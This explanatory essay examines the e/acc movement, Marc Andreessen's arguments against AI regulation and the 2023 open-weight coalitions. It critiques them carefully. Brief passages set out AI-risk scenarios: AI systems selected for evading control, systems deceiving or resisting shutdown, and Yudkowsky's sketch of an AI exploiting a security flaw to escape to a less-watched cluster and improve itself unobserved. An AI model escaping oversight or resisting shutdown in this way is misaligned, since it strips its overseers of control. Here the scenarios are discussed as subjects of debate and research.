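Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the doctrine on 10 July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that starts with the origin of life. The list relies on the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who proposed in the 2010s, while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, how lifelike order might arise in lifeless matter.

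England built on a result that Gavin Crooks published in the late 1990s. If a change in a small system releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, the change is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as its exact reversal, where k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. A change that releases heat equal to 10kT is therefore about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. When a source such as sunlight keeps feeding energy into a mixture of molecules, they shift at random between arrangements, and they rarely reverse a shift in which they absorbed a lot of energy and shed it as heat. Over time the mixture may come to look as if somebody had designed it to absorb that energy. England called this dissipative adaptation.

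Jezos and bayeslord drew a much broader conclusion, that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, energy spread too evenly to do work). But Crooks's result compares a change with its own reversal, and does not rank possible futures. For example, burning a log releases a lot of heat, and the ash will never turn back into wood, yet a log can lie in the open air for years without catching fire. England's hypothesis also concerns molecules, and physicists have derived nothing comparable for companies or nations.

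The doctrine then extends this reasoning from molecules to economies. Living things capture energy and copy themselves, so the founders treat evolution as a special case of the same tendency. Intelligence lets a creature find resources faster than evolution could adapt it. People form "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete for resources, and markets direct money to the ones that are useful to others. The founders conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence.

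Jezos and bayeslord's case against regulation uses a theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. It states that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. For example, if a population has equal numbers of two bacteria, one multiplying by 1.0 each day and the other by 1.2, the average factor starts at 1.1 and rises to about 1.109 after a day, because the faster kind now makes up more of the population. If the factors are 0.9 and 1.3, the average also starts at 1.1 but rises to about 1.136, four times the gain. They argue that regulators who force companies to behave alike reduce this variety and so slow everyone's progress.

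They add that no central authority can observe a chaotic economy well enough to steer it. Jezos's example was the COVID-19 pandemic, in which American states tried different policies and could learn from one another, while China relied on a single policy. This is the most persuasive part of the doctrine, and it doesn't depend on the physics. The economist Friedrich Hayek made much the same argument about central planning in 1945.

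Verdon, the man behind the Jezos account, has said the movement's purpose is to climb the "Kardashev gradient". In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the power they use. Carl Sagan later made this a continuous scale, K = (log₁₀P − 6)/10, where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, which gives K ≈ 0.73. A Type I civilisation uses 10^16 watts, about 500 times as much, and a Type II civilisation uses roughly the output of a star. If energy use grew by 2% a year, humanity would reach Type I in a little over three centuries.

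Nearly all that energy would end up as heat. If it came from nuclear power plants on Earth, 10^16 watts would warm the surface by about 20 watts per square metre, roughly five times the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The founders do expect civilisation to expand beyond the planet, where they note most free energy lies. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) considers their likely reply, that a superintelligent system would calculate safe margins as it grew. It objects that any such margins would be based on past events, so a civilisation running permanently near its limits would have nothing in reserve for an unprecedented one. It also concedes to the accelerationists that stagnation would be fatal.

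### Many AIs as the safeguard

The founders propose countering a rogue AI with other AIs. In the 2023 discussion, Jezos cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single method is best at every problem. He expected companies to train many specialised models on their private data, so that no laboratory would have a monopoly. bayeslord argued that if a few companies keep powerful models to themselves, the rest of society stays weak, and a criminal who obtains such a model gains a huge advantage. If everybody has the models early, bayeslord said, defences can improve gradually alongside them. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model had just leaked onto file-sharing networks, and the speakers welcomed the leak.

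bayeslord's argument fits cybersecurity fairly well, since a defender can use the same tool as the attacker to find and repair a flaw. It fits less well where attacks are much quicker than defences, as with an engineered disease. Fisher's theorem has a similar gap. In the bacteria example, a strain that does badly simply dwindles, and the rest carry on. The existential-risk argument concerns an experiment whose failure would harm everybody, including people who were trying something else, and more variety then means more chances of it happening.

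A commenter in the discussion *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* said the two camps differ mainly over whether markets naturally align AI with people's interests. Markets serve people's interests when customers can see what they are buying and can switch, but do so badly when the harm falls on third parties, which is why most countries regulate pollution. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, used the founders' evolutionary reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. He argued that companies competing to deploy AI would favour systems that gain influence and evade control, because those would spread fastest.

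O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues object in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that e/acc would manage a 21st-century technology with an 18th-century economic system. They favour an economy that does not aim at growth, so few accelerationists would accept their alternative.

### Machines as successors

Jezos and bayeslord declared that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They thought intelligence would have to move into machines to reach the stars, and compared attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth. They argued that humans would never have appeared if every species had feared its own evolutionary offshoots. They also dismissed the worry that unconscious machines might replace conscious people. They claimed that consciousness comes with enough intelligence, which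 nobody has shown, and that unconscious machines would therefore be at a disadvantage in evolution.

Critics took the founders at their word. Peter Park, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also ran a safety advocacy group, told Roose that e/acc was "a dangerous unaccountable ideology inspired by replacing humanity with AI". Defenders consider this a smear, and the same LessWrong commenter pointed out that Jezos does not expect AI to murder people and thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The New Atlantis quotes bayeslord complaining that opponents misrepresent the movement, since its founders regard "reliability engineering" as valuable work. Both defences are partly fair, but the founders did not make human survival or consent a condition of the succession they looked forward to, and many people who would not mind having successors would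 object to that omission.

Most people who used the label probably cared little about any of this. One contributor to another forum thread, *What is up with e/acc*, described the typical supporter as apolitical, fond of new technology, and inclined to equate banning AI with banning penicillin, but gave no figures. Another replied, also without figures, that many were openly interested in AI as humanity's successor.

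### The missing premise

Effective accelerationism bases its claims about what people should do on claims about what the universe does. The founders wrote that e/acc follows the "will of the universe" by "leaning into" its thermodynamic bias. David Hume pointed out in 1740 that facts alone cannot establish what ought to be. A reader of the *Notes* illustrated the problem with a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but explains that the universe wants her body to feed younger living things.

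Thermodynamics does not favour one moral outlook either. In *The Beginning and the End*, Clément Vidal recounts that Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1909, started from energy's tendency to become useless and derived a "thermodynamic imperative" to waste no free energy and make the best use of it. Verdon's movement started from the same tendency but concluded that people should use as much energy as possible.

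The founders and their defenders have tried to bridge the gap in several ways. According to a hostile participant in the thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, adherents reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But medical treatment is worthwhile even though every patient eventually dies. The founders also did not behave as if acceleration were inevitable. In the 2023 discussion, bayeslord called proposals to restrict chips and license the training of models a massive risk to acceleration. He thought chips were the most fragile part of the enterprise because so much can go wrong in making and supplying them.

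Jezos had a better answer. He said that cultures compete, and that under pressure the ones that favour growth displace the others, so anyone who wants their civilisation to last has a reason to favour growth. This does supply a premise that most people share, the wish to last. But it also makes extinction the worst possible outcome, which is a reason to be careful with any technology that might cause it. The dispute is then about how large the risk is, and the physics doesn't help answer that.

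The remaining candidate is the premise that more consciousness is better. Many effective altruists believe something close to it. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the future could contain so many lives that a person who wants as many good ones as possible should accept more than ten million years of delay to cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. On this premise, speed matters very little unless the risk of extinction is negligible. A commenter in *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)* suspected that the founders had noticed that flourishing civilisations use a lot of energy and ended up valuing the energy instead of the flourishing.

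The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of both movements, goes further and treats them as related. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of ideologies. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) lists these as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres's Truthdig essay *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (December 2023) places e/acc in this family because its founders also hope that intelligence will spread through the universe.

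Some supporters agree about this ancestry. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* traces e/acc's interests to the mailing lists of the extropians, libertarian futurists who were active mainly in the 1990s. This reading explains why the two camps argue in the same vocabulary. It explains less well why engineers who had never thought about the cosmos added the e/acc tag to their profiles, or why people with similar hopes for the future wanted opposite laws.

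### How it spread

Jezos called e/acc a "memetic warfare weapon of positivity", by which he meant an idea built to be copied. Roose quotes him as saying that many of his friends worked on powerful technologies and grew depressed because "the whole system tells them that they are bad". He wanted a culture in which engineers felt proud, so he set out to make an ideology in which "the engineers and builders are heroes".

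The New Atlantis, in a sympathetic account, explains why e/acc appealed to people who had nothing to do with AI. The American public mostly admired technology companies until about 2016. After the backlash over social media and the election of Donald Trump, many in the industry lost confidence in their own purpose. Some engineers were disheartened when prominent AI researchers also began to warn about their own work. e/acc told them that building things was good and that their critics were the problem.

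The movement's vagueness also helped it spread. bayeslord said the founders had been too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals of their critics, so they published a few principles and let sympathisers recognise one another. This left opponents with little to attack and allowed people with incompatible beliefs to use the same label, which the founders did not mind. Jezos replied "Nailed it" when Andreessen, in the 2023 discussion, defined accelerationism as the need for faster economic growth after fifty years of stagnation, without mentioning thermodynamics or machine successors.

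The movement spread mainly through its profile tag, which anyone could add and which advertised it to that person's followers. Users soon invented variants, and by September 2023 they were joking about the tags. Studio Dirt recorded a challenge to "name 10 e/acc forks" and a description of the tags as "pronouns for tech people". The New Atlantis names Andreessen, Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, the Notion co-founder Chris Prucha, the Intercom co-founder Ciaran Lee and the science investor Jim O'Neill among the sympathisers, some of whom used the tag. Sam Altman kept his distance but joked to Jezos, "you cannot out-accelerate me."

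The founders reached people outside Twitter through podcasts. Jezos and bayeslord, both still anonymous, debated AI safety on Moment of Zen. In October 2023 Andreessen named them both as "patron saints" in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

The movement also met in person. On 6 November 2023, a few hours after OpenAI's developer conference nearby, hundreds of people filled a three-storey San Francisco nightclub for a party called "Keep AI Open". A banner read "Accelerate or Die". Another sign showed "Come and Take It", a slogan used by American gun owners, beside a diagram of a neural network. The DJ was the musician Grimes, who had warned the movement's founders in an audio discussion that March that they were "freaking people out" and would provoke the regulation they opposed.

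Within weeks of the party, Altman's brief removal from OpenAI had brought the phrase into general news coverage, and US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had told a defence conference that moving fast and breaking things was too dangerous with AI. Roose thought such official warnings only convinced adherents that they had trolled the right people.

### The man behind Beff Jezos

In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a 31-year-old French-Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon and found that the voices matched. Forbes argued that the public had an interest in knowing who led a movement with growing influence. Verdon confirmed that he was Jezos, posted a photograph of himself the next day, and gave a long interview to the podcaster Lex Fridman before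 the end of the month.

The unmasking also showed that Verdon had a commercial interest. He runs Extropic, a start-up that designs chips for AI. Conventional chips use energy to suppress the random jitter of electrons, while Extropic wants to use that jitter to make the random choices many AI methods depend on. Faster AI growth would increase its sales, as well as those of the companies Andreessen and Tan invest in. The technology writer Molly White argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that effective altruism and e/acc both put a thin philosophical veneer on the industry's same old impulses. That is plausible for some of the investors who adopted the label in 2023. It fits the founders less well, since they were arguing about entropy with a dozen strangers before there was any money in it.

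In early 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk published a roughly three-hour debate between Verdon and Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy pressed Verdon on whether markets could handle technologies that are dangerous in anyone's hands, and on what rules he would accept. Verdon kept returning to the dangers of concentrated power and of laws that cannot adapt. They disagreed more about institutions than about physics. Leahy thought governments could improve enough to manage the risk, while Verdon feared that whoever received such power would keep it.

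### Nick Land and Vitalik Buterin

Accelerationism is older than e/acc. Homeland Security News Wire's *Accelerationism and the ‘Post-Labor’ Dystopia* traces the word to a 1967 novel by Roger Zelazny. The critic Benjamin Noys revived it in 2010 to describe French thinkers of the 1970s who wanted to push capitalism to its extremes. Karl Marx had made a similar argument in 1848, when he supported free trade because he believed it would hasten the revolution.

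The British philosopher Nick Land developed the darkest version of the idea at Warwick University in the 1990s. He described capitalism and technology as a single process, "techno-capital", which uses people to build its successor and then no longer needs them. According to Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), which summarises an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, Land started from a criticism of human narcissism and saw capitalism as the force best suited to end the species by creating an artificial superintelligence. Land later moved to China, shifted to the far right and adopted racist ideas about eugenics.

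Verdon and bayeslord credit Land with the idea that capitalism is a kind of intelligence, and they share his indifference to whether intelligence is biological. But Land did not promise that the results would be good for people. Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, said in the 2023 discussion that in Land's picture the machine might serve only itself, whereas in e/acc it "keeps giving". Andreessen added, "It's actually good." Lê concludes that Land's ideas "radically diverge" from today's accelerationism. The founders kept Land's account of capitalism but promised a good outcome, a large change that they did not argue for.

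They did use one of Land's methods. He coined the word "hyperstition" for ideas that make themselves true, and called the study of them the science of self-fulfilling prophecies. Investors who expect a boom, for example, help to cause one. Verdon hoped that optimism among engineers would work in much the same way.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, proposed a milder version of effective accelerationism in his essay *My techno-optimism* in November 2023. He agreed that technology has been enormously good for people and that delaying it leads to deaths. He also feared a world government as much as bayeslord did. But he made an exception for superintelligent AI, which he thought could end humanity. He doubted that a balance among many competing AIs would stay stable as they grew more powerful.

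Buterin's alternative, d/acc, calls for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. The "d" stands for "defensive", and also for "decentralised" and "democratic". His examples included vaccines and clean indoor air against epidemics, more secure software, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. These reduce the damage a dangerous group can do without anyone having to watch the whole population. D/acc addresses bayeslord's fear of surveillance better than e/acc does, because it does not depend on defence keeping up by itself.

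In January 2025, Buterin added proposals that no orthodox accelerationist could accept. He supported legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, a way to temporarily cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more. The largest AI chips would need weekly approval from international bodies to keep running. He and Verdon have since debated each other as representatives of the two positions.

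### Is the movement dead?

By 2026 some observers were saying that e/acc was over. People hardly mentioned it any more on X (formerly Twitter) or on technology podcasts, and these observers offered two explanations. One was that AI had become ordinary. In 2024 a person could still stand out by insisting that AI would change everything, but not once everybody agreed, and students had begun to worry about finding jobs. The other was that a friendlier government in Washington had given the movement what it wanted, which left it little to rebel against.

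These claims that e/acc has died out rest on impressions, not on counts of posts or profile tags. Outsiders still write about e/acc as an active movement. *Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității. Când progresul devine dogmă*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, counts it among the most influential ideologies of the age, and O'Neill and colleagues say accelerationism currently influences how companies develop AI. But critics often keep using a movement's name after its members have dropped it, so these accounts are weak evidence of an active following.

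The post-human strand has also found supporters outside e/acc. Il Giornale's *Illuminismo oscuro* (2026) reports that Wolf Tivy, a former editor of the magazine Palladium, brought Land to San Francisco in early 2026 to meet Curtis Yarvin, a writer who wants to replace democracy with rule by a chief executive. Tivy then advertised a lecture in August on "the problem of humanity". This group accepts Land's post-human conclusion, which e/acc had softened.

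Adherents who cared mainly about growth needed the label less because they had gained influence under their own names. Jim O'Neill became deputy secretary of the US health department in 2025, and Andreessen and other investors turned to elections and lobbying.

Verdon returned to hardware. In October 2025 Extropic showed its first experimental chips and published a design that it estimated could generate simple images using about one ten-thousandth of the energy a conventional graphics processor needs. The estimate comes from an analysis of small test problems, and the company has not yet shown that the advantage holds in models of the size people use.

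## What did Marc Andreessen and other investors argue?

Arguments about entropy were unlikely to persuade many legislators. The investor Marc Andreessen had discussed them sympathetically with the founders of e/acc, but he based his own case against regulating AI mostly on economics and rivalry with China. As a student in the early 1990s he led the team that built Mosaic, which Wladawsky-Berger (2023) describes as the first easy-to-use graphical web browser to run on many kinds of computer. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and earn most of their money when those companies are sold to larger ones or join the stock market. By the summer of 2023 a16z had invested in several AI companies, including OpenAI, and Andreessen had sat on the board of Facebook, now Meta, for 15 years.

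### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He began with the benefits he expected, including a patient tutor for every child and a capable assistant for every scientist. He called the fear of AI a moral panic, which he defined as a "social contagion" (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and then asked who gained from it.

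Andreessen's answer drew on the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters. Baptists wanted the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted them because the legal shops had to close. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' reasons in public while the bootleggers profited. Andreessen retold the story using the national Prohibition of the 1920s. In AI, he argued, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that only new laws can prevent a disaster, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government allowed only a few companies to build AI. He thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the American banking reform after the 2008 crisis, which Congress presented as the end of banks that were "too big to fail" but which left the biggest banks bigger.

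The theory fitted recent events. Three weeks earlier Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and a company of five people might not be able to afford a licence that OpenAI could easily pay for. But the theory explains who supports a rule, and a rule can be good even if some of its supporters are greedy. DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that damage the ozone layer, fought limits on them for years, then supported limits in the late 1980s, when it hoped to sell the substitutes. The chemists' warnings about the gases were correct whatever DuPont's motives were. The executives have not been consistent bootleggers either, since OpenAI opposed California's proposed safety law in 2024.

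Andreessen extended the label "bootlegger" to people who draw a salary or a grant for spreading alarm about AI. By that standard, it also covers an investor whose funds gain when AI companies face fewer rules. Andreessen has his own "Baptists", sincere allies whose reasons sound better to legislators than an investor's returns. They include researchers who think the danger is remote and programmers who believe in sharing software on principle.

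Bootleggers keep quiet about their financial interest, whereas a16z has announced its own. The harm also falls on different people. A licensing cartel raises prices for customers and shuts out rivals, while a missing safety rule can hurt people who never dealt with the company. Neither difference makes the investors' motives purer than those of the executives they criticise. A financial interest is a reason to check a claim carefully, and the rest of Andreessen's claims can be judged on their merits.

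### Can anyone test the fear of extinction?

In the same essay, Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a "category error". AI, he wrote, is code that people build, own and control, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. Like LeCun's remarks about baboons, this addresses the danger shown in films but not the one Bostrom described. The toaster comparison also fits poorly with Andreessen's hope that AI will help cure cancer.

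His other objection is harder to answer. He asked "What is the testable hypothesis?" and "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how people would know they were entering a danger zone, and complained that they usually replied that he couldn't prove the catastrophe would not happen.

Andreessen is right that nobody can run an experiment to settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but researchers already test smaller claims behind the argument, such as that AI systems will deceive people or resist being shut down. If increasingly capable systems did neither for years, in tests they could not recognise as tests, that would count heavily against the argument. His question about how we would know we were entering a danger zone has been at least partly answered. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy listing capabilities that would require it to add safeguards, although the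 company can change that list. Andreessen named no result that would disprove his own claim that AI will save the world.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to identify where Andreessen disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who has argued for many years that a superintelligent machine would probably kill everyone. They compared the two men's separate interviews with the podcaster Lex Fridman and did not cover Andreessen's essays.

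Their method uses three language models. Two of them separately break each guest's case into premises and conclusions, and the third reconciles the two versions. The models label each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value. They then look for premises that cannot both be true, and check whether each conflict would disappear if the speakers settled another one. A conflict that would remain is called a root. The models found four conflicts between Andreessen and Yudkowsky, two of them roots.

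| What they disagree about | Kind of claim | Root, or depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Whether arguments for extinction have testable content | Fact | Root |
| Whether the story of an AI's escape contradicts itself | Cause | Root |
| Whether an escaped AI could plausibly kill everyone | Forecast | Whether the story contradicts itself |
| What counts as unscientific speculation | Definition | Whether there is testable content |

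Andreessen thinks the catastrophe story contradicts itself because it needs a machine clever enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind obedience to a rule derails it. Yudkowsky describes a sequence in which each step makes the next one possible. Developers train a system on computers connected to the internet, the system finds a security flaw, and it moves to a computing cluster that people watch less closely, where it improves itself unobserved. The system in this sequence has a goal its makers did not intend, but it is not stupid, so the story does not contradict itself, though that doesn't show that each step is likely.

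Across all the podcast's arguments about existential risk, values made up only 11% of the roots of disagreement, against 40% for causal claims and 26% for forecasts. If that is right, evidence could in principle narrow the dispute. However, the labels may be unreliable. Yudkowsky's scenario is detailed but doesn't yet provide a test, so the "factual" root looks more like a disagreement about what counts as evidence. Koçak and colleagues concede that their scheme has no separate category for such disagreements. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they were checking whether the models had represented each speaker faithfully, not whether the models had sorted the disagreements correctly.

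### The race with China

Andreessen ended his June essay by arguing that the greatest danger was that China, and not the West, would achieve global dominance in AI. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population, and that it plans to spread this use of AI abroad through the networks and loans it offers other countries. He therefore wanted America and its allies to build AI into their economies as fast as they could, leave big companies and start-ups free to compete, and let open-weight models spread. He used Ronald Reagan's phrase "We win, they lose" to sum up this strategy.

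This is a strong argument against a pause by one country alone, and Geoffrey Hinton accepted much the same point when he left Google. It is much weaker against a rule that delays a developer by a few weeks for testing. It also holds only if whoever builds the most powerful system will control it, which safety advocates deny. If they are right, America gains nothing by building it first.

Other investors drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. In March 2024 Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, asked whether anyone would have published the Manhattan Project, and said America was in an economic war with China and had to win on AI. He opposed giving away the most powerful models, and Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open source. Both positions suited the men's business interests. OpenAI kept the weights of its leading models secret, while Meta, on whose board Andreessen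 sat, published many of its own. But a16z also owned a stake in OpenAI, so their investments don't fully explain the disagreement.

### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

On 16 October 2023, four months after the first essay, Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on the firm's site. It is about 5,200 words long, many of them in short declarations that begin "We believe", and it covers technology in general. Andreessen argues that nearly everything good comes from growth, and that technology is the only lasting source of growth. Jones (2023) quotes his prediction that the population could reach 50 billion and his description of humanity as "the apex predator". Andreessen denied that he was a utopian, but Meyer (2023) rejected this within a day in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

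Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls it "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was prevented from existing, and gives car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire as examples of deaths AI could prevent. The core of this argument is sound, because delaying a cure by a year does kill the people who needed it that year.

The argument also depends on how much a slowdown would reduce the risk of extinction. If 60 million people die each year and AI developed at full speed would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year slowdown that postpones this benefit by a year would result in 6 million more deaths. If researchers used that year to make AI safer, and so lowered the chance of extinction by an amount d, the slowdown would also save 8 billion × d lives on average, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. It breaks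 even when d is 6 million divided by 8 billion, which is 0.075 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,300.

If the risk of extinction is 1% and the extra year removes a tenth of it, the slowdown saves 8 million lives on average, more than are lost to the delay. If the year removes only a twentieth, the slowdown saves 4 million, which is fewer than are lost. A small probability of extinction can therefore outweigh millions of deaths from delay, but only if the delay reduces that probability enough. Andreessen could reply that the risk is practically zero, or that slowing America would raise it by handing the lead to China. Either reply would answer the objection, but his argument would then depend on that reply, and the accusation of murder would add nothing to it.

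The accusation also doesn't apply to most of the rules under discussion in 2023. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which biologists use in the search for drugs, took far less computation to train than the threshold in President Biden's order. Legislators could slow the largest general-purpose models without restricting much of medical AI.

In a part called "The Enemy", Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and that a campaign of demoralisation has promoted these ideas for sixty years. His list includes "existential risk", sustainability, tech ethics, risk management and social responsibility. VentureBeat also noted its inclusion of ESG (the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors apply to companies) and trust and safety, the work of keeping abuse off online platforms. Andreessen also attacks the precautionary principle,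 the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He says it "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire".

This list put people who fear extinction on the same side as people who fear biased hiring software, although the two groups had been quarrelling all year. Grouping them was poor analysis, but it was politically useful because readers who disliked any one item could see themselves as allies of everyone who disliked the others.

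The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" in place of footnotes. Most are defenders of markets and invention, such as Adam Smith, Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman. The founders of e/acc appear under their Twitter names, alongside Nick Land and John Galt, the hero of a novel by Ayn Rand. The list also includes the Italian poet Filippo Marinetti, who co-wrote the Fascist Manifesto of 1919. Andreessen had reworked a passage from Marinetti's earlier Futurist manifesto, replacing "poetry" with "technology". Critics focused on Marinetti, and fewer noticed Bertrand Russell, who spent his last years campaigning against nuclear weapons and warned in 1955 that they might end the human race. Russell admired technology but feared one part of it, and the statistician Nate Silver took a similar view of the manifesto. He agreed with 84% of its claims, but not with acceleration where AI might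 threaten human survival.

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) measured how one-sided both essays are. He read 14 texts by seven AI executives and investors and marked each sentence that treated technology as the engine of progress or the answer to social problems, or that played down a concern. He counted these sentences per 1,000 words, gave double weight to those expressing the most central ideas, and subtracted a score for sentences that admitted risks or proposed remedies other than technology. For instance, a 2,000-word text with six double-weight sentences and four ordinary ones gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points before any subtraction.

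Both of Andreessen's texts were at the one-sided extreme, and his manifesto was the only one of the 14 texts that acknowledged no risk. Among other investors, Khosla was balanced in 2017 but strongly one-sided by 2024. A 2022 book chapter co-written by Hemant Taneja of General Catalyst called for technology that "must also be good" and was almost exactly balanced.

Pérez-Urbina did the coding alone, chose the weights himself and openly opposes the doctrine he was measuring. He offers the scores as a guide to closer reading. The scores also don't distinguish good arguments from bad ones, because a sound rebuttal of an exaggerated fear raises a text's score just as an unsound one does. These objections don't undermine the finding about the manifesto, since any reader can check whether it admits a risk. Andreessen has not backed away from the manifesto. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed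 it on the firm's podcast, and a16z rebroadcast the episode on 1 January 2026.

### Little Tech

The manifesto stated the firm's beliefs but gave no programme. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set one out in *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024. They call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups, which they name "Little Tech". They argue that a successful company eventually stops competing and starts lobbying for rules that it can meet and newcomers cannot. They say start-ups cannot respond because they have no presence in Washington. This repeats the earlier argument about "bootleggers", who want regulation for profit, but leaves out the "Baptists", who sincerely believe it is needed.

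The economic reason is that much of the cost of obeying a rule is the same for every company. If audits and lawyers cost $2 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of it on them, and a start-up with $5 million spends 40%. There is evidence for this. When the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by about 15%, and that Google lost less than its smaller rivals.

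Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies, as a compute threshold does. Almost no start-up can afford to train a model above the threshold in Biden's order. The better argument for Little Tech is that a rule forcing Meta to stop publishing its models would also hurt the start-ups that build on them. Andreessen and Horowitz do not make this argument in the agenda, where AI is one of several grievances and comes after cryptocurrency.

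Some of the other grievances concern investors at least as much as founders. Andreessen and Horowitz object to a proposed tax on unrealised gains, meaning the rise in value of shares that the owner has not yet sold, which would fall directly on venture capitalists. They also object when regulators stop big companies from buying start-ups. Such sales are one of the main ways a16z makes money, but they also enlarge the incumbents that Andreessen and Horowitz present as the problem.

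Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, objected that Andreessen Horowitz was presenting its own interests as those of small companies. He pointed out that the firm had given nearly $50 million to political committees since December 2023, most of it to the cryptocurrency industry's main committee. Andreessen and Horowitz were open about such spending in the agenda, where they promised to support politicians who backed start-ups and oppose those who did not, whatever their party or other views. In the summer of 2024, the firm was already campaigning against California's AI safety bill.

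## How did researchers, open-source engineers and investors come to sign the same letters?

Andreessen Horowitz found many of the allies it needed in the second half of 2023. Across six public documents between June and December, famous scientists, start-up founders, open-source programmers and three government ministers signed alongside investors or large companies. Nobody signed all six, and the signatories disagreed about how much regulation AI needs, but most wanted to keep governments from restricting open weights.

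### From the European letter to the AI Alliance

European industry acted first. The European Union was finishing its AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. On 30 June more than 150 executives, from companies including Renault, Heineken, Airbus and Siemens, responded with an open letter to the EU's institutions. The Airbus chairman René Obermann, the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg and Cédric O, a former French digital minister, led the campaign for the letter, and Yann LeCun signed it. The executives warned that compliance costs would drive companies and investment out of Europe. They wanted broad principles, applied by a body of experts, instead of detailed rules.

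Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models with open weights, on 18 July. Alongside it, Meta (2023) published a three-sentence endorsement of its "open innovation approach", signed by about 100 people. The signatories included professors in Kinshasa and Seoul, executives at the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and seven people from Andreessen Horowitz. Marc Andreessen was listed as co-founder of that firm, with no mention of his seat on Meta's board.

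In the same month BCS, the British professional body for computing, collected more than 1,300 signatures for a letter calling AI a force for good, not an existential threat. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, led the signatories. The letter was the most direct attack on the extinction warnings, but its signatories still wanted properly funded regulators, a code of conduct and professional standards for people who work on AI. BCS grants professional qualifications in computing, so it stood to gain from such standards.

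On 31 October, the day before a British government summit on AI safety, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. Signatories included Andrew Ng, LeCun and Arthur Mensch, head of the French start-up Mistral, as well as the Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. The signatories accepted that criminals could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and wanted governments to support open models so that outsiders could examine them and new companies could compete.

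Not all signatories of this statement opposed regulation. A week later, in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI*, two of them welcomed parts of President Biden's new executive order and asked for stricter enforcement of competition law. They complained that big companies had already bought up or invested in the leading AI laboratories. They disagreed with Andreessen and Horowitz on that point.

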